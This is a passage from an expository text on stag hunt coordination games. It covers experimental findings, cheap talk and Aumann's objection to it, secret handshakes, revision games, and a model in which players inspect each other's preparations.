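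Goeree and Holt's results also make sense if people choose imperfectly. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe and extend, players choose better options more often, though not always, and allow for the same imperfection in others. In the usual version, a hunter in the running example chooses stag with probability

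*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*λ*(5*p* − 3)</sup>),

where *λ* measures how strongly differences in payoff affect the choice. The same *p* appears on both sides because each hunter's chance of hunting stag depends on the other's. With *λ* = 2, there is an equilibrium in which each hunts stag about 98 per cent of the time and another in which they almost always hunt hare. With *λ* = 1, the choices are noisier and only one equilibrium is left, in which each hunts stag about 6 per cent of the time. Careless choices can therefore make joint cooperation impossible to sustain, even if everyone understands the game.

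Kovach and Tserenjigmid add that people choose some options more often than the payoffs alone would justify, perhaps because those options stand out or are less likely to cause regret. If standing out makes stag worth one extra point to each hunter, the equilibrium at *λ* = 1 moves from 6 per cent stag to 94 per cent. These numbers are not forecasts, because Kovach and Tserenjigmid apply their model to other games, such as matching pennies. But near the threshold, a small change in how people see the options can decide the outcome.

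### People hunt stag more often than theory predicts

Global games and the models of rare mistakes both predict hare in any two-player game with a threshold above one half. In experiments, people sometimes choose stag when the threshold is above one half and sometimes choose hare when it is below.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments. In each experiment, two players chose without communicating and changed partners between rounds. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 of the 18 versions of the game, but by the eighth round of those versions, everyone was hunting stag in some sessions and nobody was in others. Whether hare was risk-dominant was a poor predictor of what any single group would do, but people hunted stag more often when the threshold was lower, and this relationship grew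 stronger with experience.

One of the eight experiments shows that the threshold is not the only thing that matters. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001) compared three games that all had a threshold of 0.8. In each game, two stag hunters got 45 each and a lone stag hunter got 0.

| Hare, if the other hunts stag | Hare, if the other hunts hare | Advantage of hare at even odds |
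|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 15 |
| 40 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 42 | 12 | 4.5 |

The last column shows how much more a player can expect from hare than from stag if the other player is equally likely to choose either. For each game, eight groups of eight people played 75 rounds. Groups moved to hare sooner, and more often, when its advantage was larger. A smaller advantage therefore gives an organiser more time to raise players' confidence before they abandon stag.

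Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which each player made choices in 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each time. Two stag hunters got 90 points, two hare hunters got 60, and the other two payoffs varied. These six games show the range of results.

| Belief threshold | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
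| 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

Stag was risk-dominant in the top three games, but by the end of the third, most players had given it up. In another game with a threshold of 0.43, one session ended with more than 90 per cent of players hunting stag and another with less than 20 per cent. The game with a threshold of 0.8 also did better than two of the games with lower thresholds. In that game, players lost only 5 points by switching to hare against a stag hunter, and only 20 by being left to hunt stag alone.

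The game with a threshold of 0.62 is closest to the running example. When Dal Bó and colleagues had people play it by itself, rather than alongside 15 others, stag hunting was more common from the start and rose to high levels with experience. The researchers suspected that handling 16 games at once had made the task too complicated. But when they complicated the single game by adding three intermediate actions, people behaved much as they had with two actions. It is still unclear why people are more cautious when they play several games at once, and the percentages in the table may not apply to a group with only one project to think about.

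General risk aversion does not seem to explain the results. Some players were paid in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of money, which should make even a risk-averse person care only about the expected number of points. By the last round, these players were choosing stag about as often as the others. Those who held back apparently did so because they doubted the other players, and insurance against ordinary bad luck would not have removed those doubts.

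Strangers who meet only once can also be more willing to cooperate than the theory suggests. In *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation*, Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos (2019) had 436 people each play one stag hunt online. Two stag hunters got 40 cents each, a lone stag hunter got 5 cents, and hare always paid 25 cents. Hare was risk-dominant, since stag paid more on average only if the partner's chance of choosing stag was above 0.57, but 63 per cent of players chose stag. At that rate, stag paid an average of 27 cents, about 2 cents more than hare.

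Capraro and colleagues also asked why people chose stag. Each participant decided whether to give all three members of a group 13 cents each, or to give one of the others 23 cents without reducing anyone else's share. The experimenters described the larger total as "generous" to half of the participants and as "unfair" to the rest. Among those who heard it called unfair, 73 per cent of the people who chose it had hunted stag, compared with 59 per cent of those who chose equal shares. This suggests that some people hunt stag because they care about the total, even when it is described as wrong. Among those who heard it called generous, there was no such link, and the difference between the two halves was not statistically reliable. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that people hunt stag because they care about the total, and none to the rival idea that people who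 do whatever sounds morally right are more likely to hunt stag.

### What to measure before choosing a remedy

An organiser should find out six things.

- **What each player stands to gain and lose.** The payoffs from success, from playing safe and from being left stranded determine each player's threshold, and it may differ from one player to the next. The cost of a wrong choice affects how quickly people give up on stag.
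- **How many absences the project can survive.** Room for even one or two makes joining much less risky. Everyone should also know how many people are taking part.
- **What each player expects the others to do.** This needs a separate question from what the player intends to do, because a group can be full of willing people who doubt one another.
- **Whether the players' doubts have a common cause.** If everyone is worried about the same rumour, one piece of news may settle it. If each is worried about a different person, the organiser has to deal with each doubt separately.
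- **What happened last time.** Groups tend to stay close to where they start, so a group with a record of failure needs more help than its payoffs would suggest.
- **How readily each person takes this kind of risk.** *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) offers a way to test this. Participants chose between stag and hare several times while the sure payoff from hare varied, and each got a score for how often they chose stag. Choosing stag counted for more when it required less confidence in the other player. A low score identifies someone who holds back even when the threshold is low, and who may not join just because the organiser improves the payoffs.

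## Letting the players talk first

In most of the experiments so far, the players could not talk before choosing. Outside the laboratory people usually can, and the easiest way to raise each other's confidence is to say what they plan to do. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues, against two common views, that players can have a reason to tell the truth even when lying carries no penalty, and that talking does not guarantee they will settle on the best equilibrium. A message has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, but a listener who believes it may act on it, and his action does affect her payoff. If the two want similar things, she loses by misleading him.

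Talk can still fail completely. If Ben ignores whatever Ann says, she may as well speak at random, and if she speaks at random, he is right to ignore her. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Every game with cheap talk has one, so a round of talk never rules out everyone hunting hare. Farrell and Rabin think people who share a language instead start from what the words ordinarily mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

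### When to believe a promise

A listener can apply two tests to a statement of intent. The statement is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once she thinks the listener believes her. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and don't mind which of three good restaurants they choose. Susan says she is going to the second one. If she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects him there and wants to go there herself, so the statement is self-committing. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because she would eat alone. The statement is therefore also self-signalling, and Roberto can trust it.

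A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests, because the speaker does better by defecting even if the listener believes her, and she wants him to cooperate whatever she plans to do.

The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing in every stag hunt, because a hunter who expects her partner to hunt stag wants to join him. Whether it is also self-signalling depends on what a hare hunter gains when her partner hunts stag.

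### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann published a stag hunt in 1990 in which he thought talk would achieve nothing. One hunter's payoffs are below, and the other hunter faces the same payoffs.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 8 | 7 |

The belief threshold is seven eighths. Suppose Ann has decided to hunt hare. She gets 8 if Ben hunts stag and 7 if he also hunts hare, perhaps because she has the hares to herself when he is away. So she wants him to think she will hunt stag. She wants the same if she has decided to hunt stag. Ben hears the same promise either way, so he learns nothing from it. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag in this game is not self-enforcing. According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), this argument helped persuade Harsanyi to give up payoff dominance in favour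 of risk dominance.

In the running example, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever her partner does, so she gains nothing by lying to lure her partner to the stag. Telling the truth doesn't raise her payoff either, but a slight dislike of lying would be enough to keep her honest.

An organiser can check whether Aumann's objection applies by comparing T, what a player gets by playing safe while the other cooperates, with P, what each gets when both play safe. The objection applies if T is greater than P, but not if they are equal. If T is smaller than P, a player who intends to play safe would lose by promising to cooperate.

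A belief threshold also limits how common lying can be before a promise fails to persuade the listener. Suppose Ben thinks there is an even chance that Ann has decided on stag, and that she will certainly say so if she has. If every hare hunter would make the same promise, hearing it leaves his estimate at 50 per cent. If only half of them would, his estimate rises to two thirds, which is enough for him to hunt stag in the running example. In Aumann's game, where players have a reason to lie, the promise would convince him only if fewer than one hare hunter in seven would lie.

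These calculations assume that Ann made up her mind before she spoke. The economist Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that the order matters. If Ann speaks before deciding and expects Ben to believe her, her best choice is stag, which pays 9 rather than 8. Charness considers both arguments consistent, since each depends on what the players expect.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's objection but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal in coordinating on the stag. They compare the hunters' talk with price-fixing. When a firm proposes to a rival that both cut output, the proposer wants the rival to agree even if the proposer plans to cheat. By Aumann's reasoning the proposal is uninformative, yet competition law treats such conversations as dangerous, and experiments generally support that treatment.

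### Pairs who could send a message

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), the first well-known test, used a game in which Aumann's objection does not apply. A player who chose hare always got 800 points, two stag hunters got 1,000 each, and a lone stag hunter got nothing, so the threshold was 0.8. People played 22 rounds. In the last 11, no pair both chose stag without messages. When one player could announce a choice beforehand, 53 per cent of pairs did, and when both could, 90 per cent did.

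Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the objection with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds on a computer, with a different partner every time. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", knowing they did not have to keep to it. One game had the same payoffs as Cooper and colleagues'. In the other, two hare hunters got 700 each, but a hare hunter whose partner hunted stag got 900.

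Messages raised the share of pairs who hunted stag together from 2 to 70 per cent in the first game, but only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent in the second. More than 80 per cent of announcements were for stag in both games, but when both players had announced stag, they both hunted it 93 per cent of the time in the first game and only 25 per cent in the second.

Talk even made mismatches more common in the second game, where one player hunted stag and the other hare in 47 per cent of pairs with messages, compared with 27 per cent without. Some people believed the promises and earned less as a result. Given how the others behaved, the most profitable strategy was to announce stag and then hunt hare.

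Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which a hare hunter did better if her partner hunted hare too, so a false promise of stag would hurt the person who made it. This should have encouraged honesty, and people did mostly keep their agreements. But about half of the announcements were for hare, and the players settled on hare, so credible messages can also help people coordinate on the worse outcome. Two hare hunters got 900 each and two stag hunters 1,000, and many players apparently preferred to secure the 900.

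Charness got a much more hopeful result in Barcelona. His 252 participants played for ten rounds, mostly in groups of 12 or 18. In each pair, one randomly chosen player marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, which the experimenters passed to the other player. Players got 90 each if both hunted stag and 70 each if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, the hare hunter got 80 and the stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. The version with 0 is Aumann's game with the payoffs multiplied by ten.

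When the sender wrote the message before choosing, 86 per cent of pairs hunted stag together, compared with 16 per cent without messages. Senders promised stag 95 per cent of the time and kept 94 per cent of those promises. Results did not clearly differ between thresholds of two thirds and seven eighths.

Charness then tested Farrell's point about timing by making senders choose before they wrote their message. Only 38 per cent of pairs hunted stag together. Senders still claimed stag 82 per cent of the time, but only 57 per cent of those claims were true. Players met only others in their own set of six, and results varied widely between sets. In one set, both sender and receiver always hunted stag after a claim of stag, while in another they did so only 3 times out of 46. Messages sent after the choice helped so unevenly that the most cautious statistical test found no significant difference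 from play without messages.

To test whether the Barcelona senders had simply felt bound by what they had written, Charness had other people play a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of slips. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time but kept only about one promise in ten. So a written promise was not enough to make people act against a clear material interest, although it may have had some effect when keeping it was also in their interest.

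### Why the results differ

The next table compares the two-player experiments. The last two columns show how often both players hunted stag.

| Experiment | Who sent messages | Does a hare hunter gain if the other hunts stag? | Threshold | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0.80 | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | No | 0.80 | 0% | 90% |
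| Clark and colleagues | Both players | No | 0.80 | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both players | Yes | 0.875 | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | One player, before choosing | Yes | 0.67 to 0.875 | 16% | 86% |
| Charness | One player, after choosing | Yes | 0.86 | 13% | 38% |

The Manchester results look like good evidence for Aumann, since Clark and colleagues changed only the payoffs between their two games. The new payoffs also raised the threshold slightly, but people played both games similarly when they could not talk, so the extra risk is unlikely to explain the whole gap that appeared when they could.

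But when Charness ran that second game in Barcelona, 84 per cent of pairs hunted stag together, so the payoffs alone cannot account for the Manchester result. In his version, only one player in each pair sent a message, it was on paper instead of a screen, and the students came from a different university. Charness did not try to separate the effects of these differences and drew no firm conclusion about them.

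Expectations may explain much of the difference. Given how people behaved, the best strategy in Barcelona was to promise to hunt stag and then do so, while in the second game in Manchester it was to make the same promise and break it. Both patterns could sustain themselves, since people have good reason to keep their word when they expect others to. A group's past experience with promises may therefore matter as much as the payoffs.

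Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, give another explanation of why messages can work even when they are not self-signalling. In one of their examples, a player can take a safe 10, or gamble on getting 11 if his partner cooperates and 0 if she does not. She gains by cooperating whatever he does. If he were certain that she understood this, he would gamble without any message from her. But he has to be 91 per cent sure that she will cooperate, and many people would not risk 10 to gain 1. A message from her helps because it makes him more confident that she understands the game.

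In the formal model, people think different numbers of steps ahead. The simplest players choose at random and report their choice honestly. A one-step player assumes that the partner is one of these, and a two-step player assumes that the partner is a one-step player. All players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying.

Suppose only one person can speak in the running example. A one-step speaker thinks his partner will choose at random no matter what he says. He expects 2.5 from stag and 3 from hare, so he announces hare and hunts it. A two-step speaker expects his partner to believe him, so he announces stag and hunts it. If both can speak, even a one-step player may hear his partner promise stag, believe it and hunt stag too. This could explain why Cooper and colleagues found that two messages worked better than one. The second Manchester game, where so many agreements to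 hunt stag collapsed, is harder to explain with this theory.

Messages from both players are less useful when the players disagree about *which* stag to hunt. In the battle of the sexes, each player is likely to announce the outcome they prefer, so the announcements conflict. Farrell and Rabin liken this to two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. They cite an earlier experiment on a similar game, where messages from both players worked much less well than a message from one. An organiser might therefore let one person propose the plan and then ask everyone whether they will take part.

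### Groups of nine

In larger groups, one broken promise can ruin the result. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) tested 28 groups of nine people, each for eight rounds. Some groups chose effort levels from 1 to 7 in the weakest-link game, at which van Huyck and colleagues' large groups had failed. Others played the version in which the group's median choice sets the result. In the sessions with messages, every player announced a number before each round and then saw how many people had announced each number.

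Blume and Ortmann counted a group as successful if most of its members chose 7 by the end.

| Game | Successful groups without messages | Successful groups with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Median choice sets the result | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Lowest choice sets the result | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

This is a lenient measure for the weakest-link game, because a group can meet it even if one member chooses 1. Earnings are a stricter measure. A player could earn at most $10.40 over eight rounds, and members of the four silent groups averaged between $4.23 and $4.90. Six of the eight groups that could talk averaged more than $7, though in only one did everyone choose 7 in every round. The other two averaged $4.72 and $3.90, which was no better than the silent groups.

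Messages did not help the weakest-link groups at the start. About 80 per cent of players chose 7 in the first round, whether or not they could talk. Among those who announced 7, 86 per cent kept their word, but at that rate all nine members of a group would do so only about one time in four. Messages helped later, when the groups that could talk mostly kept effort high after early disappointments.

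One of the two unsuccessful groups sank to the lowest effort, and the other settled at around 4 and 5. Many players in these groups announced 7 but chose a lower effort, and the messages lost their meaning. Others announced the lowest effort and chose it. The theory does not readily explain this honesty, though Blume and Ortmann suggest that these players did not want to mislead people who would suffer for it.

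All these groups could send messages from the first round. Blume and Ortmann leave open whether messages would also help a group that had already failed to coordinate without them.

### When breaking a promise hurts

So far, players have lost nothing by lying. If people dislike breaking their word, a promise changes their own incentives. Guilt then works like the court's fine in the first section, but nobody has to collect it. Suppose a hunter in the running example promises to hunt stag, and guilt about breaking that promise would lower her payoff from hare from 3 to 2.5. Her threshold for hunting stag drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

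Guilt also makes promises more informative. In the running example, any dislike of lying stops a hare hunter from promising stag, since she has nothing to gain by it. In Aumann's game she can gain up to 1 by misleading her partner, so guilt has to reduce her payoff by more than 1 to reliably deter her. Her partner also has to know, or at least suspect, that she would feel guilty about lying.

Some theorists have claimed that even a minute preference for honesty is enough to bring about the efficient outcome. Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2008 that if players are honest whenever lying would not raise their payoff, the efficient outcome is the only one that survives in an evolving population, as Heller and Sturrock recount in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* (2020). Heller objected in 2014 that this result depends on a jump in preferences, and that small lying costs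 do not produce it by themselves. The players in Demichelis and Weibull's model will lie for the smallest gain but not for nothing, and few real people are like that.

Moderate guilt about breaking a promise can work better than strong guilt. Heller and Sturrock study two partners who each promise a level of effort and then choose one. Each partner always wants to do slightly less than the other, so the game is not a stag hunt. If they feel little guilt about breaking a promise, their promises are worthless and neither makes any effort. If they feel a great deal, each knows that both will have to do roughly what they promised, so each tries to promise a little less than the other, and again they end up with nothing. Partners who feel moderate guilt do best, because their promises carry some weight but they can still respond to each other.

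Heller and Sturrock also find that a moderate dislike of breaking promises can spread through a population by imitation, provided that partners can see how strongly the other holds it. This is difficult for strangers. The lesson for a stag hunt is more tentative because the hunters don't want to undercut each other. Still, people who fear being trapped by a promise may refuse to make one, so an organiser who treats every change of plan as a betrayal could hear fewer honest statements of intent.

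### The secret handshake

Messages can also help in a population that has always hunted hare, through what game theorists call the secret handshake. Suppose a few newcomers arrive who touch their left ear before each hunt. They hunt stag with anyone who does the same and hare with everyone else. In the running example, hare hunters get 3 whomever they meet, while newcomers get 3 with a hare hunter and 5 with each other. The newcomers do better on average, so others copy them, and stag hunting spreads.

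With a signal, stag hunters can start to spread when they are a tiny share of the population, instead of needing 60 per cent, because they hunt stag only with people who have sent the signal. The signal needs no prior meaning, but it has to be one that nobody already uses.

Impostors, who touch their ear and then hunt hare, can bring the problem back. A newcomer who meets an impostor gets 0, so newcomers do better than impostors only if they outnumber them by more than three to two, which is the same 60 per cent threshold applied to people who make the sign. In the running example, impostors still get only 3, so they have no advantage over ordinary hare hunters. In Aumann's game, they get 8 when they fool a newcomer and 7 otherwise, so they do better than ordinary hare hunters. Newcomers would have to outnumber them by more than seven to one to do better than they do.

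Blume and Ortmann report that theorists have used this argument to predict the efficient outcome in a large class of games. Their own experiment gave a hint of similar behaviour. About half the players changed their message at least once, possibly to see whether a new pattern of announcements would change the group's choices, but they might equally have been learning or bargaining. Eight rounds are also too few to show a convention spreading through a population.

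### Pretending that stag is always right

John Wentworth, who writes about coordination and AI alignment, describes a less honest way to get a group to hunt stag. Its members all pretend to believe that stag is obviously the correct choice, no matter what. Each person sees the others pretending and concludes that they will hunt stag. Stag then really is the best choice for each person, so the group reaches the good equilibrium.

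This gets around Aumann's objection because the players don't have to believe what anyone says, only that the others will go along with it. But a single person can spoil it by pointing out that stag isn't *always* right, even if that person is willing to hunt stag today. Wentworth therefore expects people who insist on literal truth to be unusually bad at cooperating this way.

This kind of pretence can hurt a group when circumstances change. If a hare in the running example rises in value to 6, everyone should stop hunting stag, which is still worth only 5 to each hunter. A group that treats saying so as disloyal may carry on, and each member then loses 1 on every hunt. Wentworth thinks that people who value accuracy should look for another way to coordinate, partly because he expects such pretence to break down as groups grow. He offers no data on how often groups behave like this. He also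 leaves out an honest alternative that the payoffs allow, in which a hunter says that stag is worth hunting only if the others come, and that she will be there.

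## Letting players announce, watch and revise before anything counts

A hunter who says she will hunt stag if her partner comes still has to choose before she knows whether he will. After a single exchange of messages, she cannot respond if he changes his mind. One remedy is a preparation period in which each player posts an intended action for the other to see and can change it until a deadline. Confidence can then build in steps, because each player who posts stag gives the other a reason to post stag too.

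*Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) studies a general version of this arrangement. Players prepare initial actions, get chances to revise them at random times, and watch each other throughout. Only the actions in place at the deadline affect payoffs. *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2014) compares this arrangement to the half hour before trading starts on stock exchanges such as Nasdaq and Euronext. Traders can see the posted orders and withdraw or change their own, but any order still there when the market opens is binding.

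### Working back from the deadline

Suppose Ann and Ben face the payoffs of the running example and both start with hare posted. Each gets turns at random moments, never at the same time as the other, and can change the posted choice only on those turns.

If both players have posted stag, neither will change, because each is set to get 5, the highest payoff, and a player who switched to hare might not get another turn to switch back. If only Ann has posted stag, Ben will post stag at his next turn, because that guarantees him 5. So if Ann posts stag first and keeps it, she gets 5 if Ben has at least one more turn and 0 if he has none. Hare would give her 3, so posting stag first is better for her if Ben's chance of another turn is above 0.6.

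The same threshold now applies to whether Ben will have time to respond, so Ann no longer has to guess what he intends. It is easier for an organiser to give people more time than to change what they think of one another.

If turns arrive at an average rate of *r* per minute and *t* minutes remain, Ben's chance of at least one more turn is 1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, which is above 0.6 when *rt* is above about 0.92. With one turn a minute on average, Ann can safely post stag first if at least 55 seconds remain.

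That bound is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because it leaves out Ann's option of changing back. If she gets a turn before Ben does, she can return to hare and get 3. If Ben gets the first turn, she gets 5. These two cases are equally likely, and the chance that at least one player gets a turn is 1 − e<sup>−2*rt*</sup>, so near the deadline Ann's expected payoff from posting stag first is 4(1 − e<sup>−2*rt*</sup>). This is above 3 when *rt* is above about 0.69, or 42 seconds at one turn a minute. At that threshold, Ben has only an even chance of another turn. If more time remains, posting stag at once is also better for Ann than leaving hare up and hoping that Ben will post stag first.

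The next table shows how the hunt turns out if both players follow this reasoning from a start of hare and hare.

| Average number of turns each player gets | Both end on stag | One ends on stag alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 68% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 4% |
| 5 | 98% | 1% |

Making turns twice as frequent has the same effect as making the period twice as long. A short period tempts a player to go first but often leaves the other no time to follow.

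Calcagno and colleagues prove that in any two-player game with one outcome that both players strictly prefer to every other, a long enough revision period leads to that outcome with probability close to 1 in every equilibrium. If the players choose their own starting posts instead of starting with hare, both post stag immediately and never change.

The result holds even when the safe outcome is risk-dominant. In one of Calcagno and colleagues' examples, two cooperators get 2 each, a lone cooperator gets −10, and the safe action gives 1. Without revisions, a player would need to be about 92% sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating. The result also covers Aumann's game, where a player who sees the other post stag will match it, because matching gives 9 and exploiting it gives 8.

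Global games and the models of rare mistakes give the opposite result for games with high thresholds. Calcagno and colleagues attribute the difference partly to each player knowing who her partner is and expecting her post to affect what he posts next. In a large anonymous population, nobody reacts to one person's choice, so nobody can start the process alone. The same would be true of a public board with a thousand unnamed entries, even if everyone could read it.

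### Larger groups

With two players, the one who hasn't yet posted stag can complete the plan at his next turn. In a larger group, the first person to post stag has to wait for several others, and some who have already posted may withdraw in the meantime.

If a hunt needs all ten hunters and each posts stag at the first opportunity, the first to post needs the other nine all to get a turn. The chance of this is above 0.6 when *rt* is above about 2.9, so ten hunters need roughly three times as long as two. The main difficulty, though, is that the calculation assumes nobody will withdraw, which the theory does not guarantee for every group.

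Calcagno and colleagues give a three-player example in which this procedure can fail. Each player gets 1 if all three cooperate, and everyone gets −1 if exactly two do. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1 and the other two get 0. When two players have posted cooperation and the third has not, either of the two can secure 0 by withdrawing, which leaves the other with −1. Neither knows who will get the next turn, so each withdraws at the first opportunity, even though the third player would have joined them if his turn had come first. The outcome then depends on what the players posted at the start, however long the revision period lasts.

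The guarantee extends to larger groups whose members' interests are similar enough. Similarity depends on the ratio between two players' losses when the group falls short of the best outcome, with each loss measured as a share of the most that player could lose. If everyone gets turns equally often, the largest such ratio must be below 2 in a group of three and below 1.125 in a group of ten.

The running example doesn't meet this condition with three hunters. When one stays away, a stranded stag hunter loses all of her 5, while the absentee loses only 2 of his, a ratio of 2.5. The hunters may still succeed, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. An organiser can meet the condition by having the hunters share everything they catch equally. They then all gain and lose by the same amount, so the guarantee applies to a group of any size, though they have to trust one another to share.

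### Rival stags

Revision can also settle which of several good outcomes players coordinate on, though not always fairly. In Demski's example, two friends want to meet but prefer different pubs. Each would rather hold out at first, hoping the other will give in, but near the deadline would rather give in than drink alone.

Calcagno and colleagues show that the player who can hold out longer gets their way. When payoffs are as symmetrical as the friends', that is the player who gets turns less often. If Alice checks her messages once an hour on average and Bob checks his twice an hour, then by their formula Bob is ready to give in with about 24 minutes left, and Alice only with about 16. Bob knows this, so they meet at Alice's pub. If they check equally often, the theory doesn't determine which pub they choose.

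People who prefer one version of the plan therefore have a reason to post early and then become hard to reach. An organiser can make this fairer by giving everyone chances to revise at the same average rate, or by having the group agree on one version before the revision period begins.

### When the posts weaken near the deadline

Letting players revise their choices doesn't turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. According to Calcagno and colleagues, Kamada and Kandori proved that if players have a limited number of actions, revise at separate times and each have one action that is always best for them, they end up taking that action. In a prisoner's dilemma where the only actions are "cooperate" and "defect", both players therefore defect.

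Cooperation becomes possible if players can vary how much they cooperate. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies dilemmas of this kind, in which players revise at the same moments. Each player follows a cooperative plan because the other would retaliate for any departure from it. As the deadline approaches, less time remains for retaliation, so the plan has to become less cooperative. Earlier strategies punished a single departure by defecting until the end. The paper's strategy copes better with mistakes because players defect for only part of the remaining time and then return to the plan.

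A stag hunt doesn't need such threats, because a player who has seen the other post stag would hurt herself by abandoning stag. An organiser can also use this to check which game the group is playing. If posts become less generous as the deadline approaches, some players probably expect to gain by letting the others down.

### What happens in experiments

*A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (Avoyan and Ramos, 2023) tests a weakest-link game in which players could talk beforehand and gradually became committed to what they said. *Coordination via delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2023) describes an earlier version of the design, in which players revised their choices at random, separate times, as in Calcagno and colleagues' theory.

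In theory, this procedure leaves the efficient outcome as the only equilibrium. In the laboratory, Avoyan and Ramos found that it significantly raised players' earnings and led to more efficient outcomes than several forms of non-binding communication. Players in those comparisons could communicate too, so talk alone can't explain the improvement, and the partial commitment seems to have helped.

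Watching one another helps somewhat even when nothing is binding. In *continuous-time cheap talk*, players see everyone's messages at all times and can change their own as often as they like before choosing. *The effect of continuous-time cheap talk in the experimental minimum effort game* reports that players chose higher effort after this kind of talk than after a single round of messages. It also reports that groups in which everyone chose the maximum effort in the first two rounds eventually reached the efficient outcome. The good start may not have caused the later success, because groups of trusting people would probably do well in both early and late rounds.

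Binding the players does not by itself ensure the better outcome, either. Calcagno and colleagues cite an experiment that imitated the period before a market opens, but with only one round of simultaneous preliminary choices. These choices were fully binding in one version and not binding at all in the other. Some groups reached efficient outcomes and others inefficient ones, as the theory allows in both versions. The players lacked the chance to see another player's choice and respond while it stayed in place.

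### Inspecting the other side's preparations

Outside the laboratory, people often have no board to post on, but they can still watch each other prepare. In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2026) gives the example of soldiers who monitor an ally's troop movements before a joint attack. In his model, each attempt at a hunt has three stages.

1. Each hunter packs either stag gear or hare nets.
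2. Each looks at the other's equipment from a distance and may misread it.
3. Each decides whether to go ahead or abort. If either aborts, both start again, and the delay makes whatever they eventually catch worth a little less to them.

In Kuhle's version of the fable, a hunter who spots a mismatch makes enough noise to scare off both the stags and the hares. Neither hunter can lead by example, because they pack at the same time and both can repack whenever a hunt is aborted.

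Without mistakes, all hare is still an equilibrium, because if both hunters always pack nets and go ahead, neither gains by packing stag gear. But suppose Ben packs stag gear by mistake on one attempt in 20 and always goes ahead with whatever he has packed. Ann can then pack stag gear every time, abort whenever she sees nets, and go ahead when she sees stag gear. In the running example, if she never misreads his equipment, she gets 5 after 20 attempts on average. This is better than taking 3 immediately as long as each delay reduces the value of the catch by less than about 3.5 per cent.

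Her eyesight has to be very good, because stag gear is so rare. Suppose she reads Ben's equipment correctly nine times out of ten. In 1,000 attempts, Ben packs for stag 50 times, and she recognises it 45 times. He packs nets 950 times, and she mistakes them for stag gear 95 times. So when she thinks she sees stag gear, she is right in only 45 of 140 cases, or 32 per cent, which is well below her threshold of 60 per cent. Even if delays did her no harm, she would need to read his equipment correctly about 97 per cent of the time for the strategy to beat hunting hare.

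Kuhle proves a general version of this argument. He assumes that both players occasionally prepare for stag by mistake and go ahead if the other's equipment looks right. For any fixed rate of such mistakes, the probability that the players hunt stag together approaches 1 in every equilibrium as inspection errors and the loss from starting again approach zero. This is true even if hare is risk-dominant, and even if a hare hunter gains when the other hunts stag, as in Aumann's game. Neither player can preserve the hare equilibrium by threatening to punish the other for aborting, because the mistakes happen regardless of what came before.

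The argument therefore depends on each attempt bringing a new chance of a mistake, so that Ann can expect to meet one eventually. If Ben were someone who never packs for stag, she could wait forever. Kuhle leaves open what happens when players differ in this lasting way and learn about each other from what they see. He also presents no experiment, so it is unclear whether real people would abort 19 hunts in the hope of a twentieth.

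### The right to call it off

Kuhle's result also depends on each player's power to stop the hunt. If either can force it to go ahead without penalty, every equilibrium of the original game returns, though the all-hare equilibrium does so only if mistaken preparations for stag are no more common than the belief threshold, which is high for a mistake rate. Ann can no longer protect herself by aborting when she sees nets, because Ben can start the hunt anyway and leave her with stag gear and no partner.

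If forcing a hunt lowers a player's payoff by more than a hare hunter could earn from it, nobody with nets will force one, and everyone hunting stag is again the selected outcome. A small reduction isn't enough. In Kuhle's example, a player gets 4 from a shared stag, 2.9 from hare if the other also hunts hare, and 3 from hare if the other hunts stag. If forcing lowers the payoff by only 0.01, hare can survive even when inspection is 99 per cent accurate and delays reduce payoffs only slightly. A player with nets forces the hunt when the other seems to have stag gear, and so to be hoping to cooperate, because this brings nearly 3 right away.

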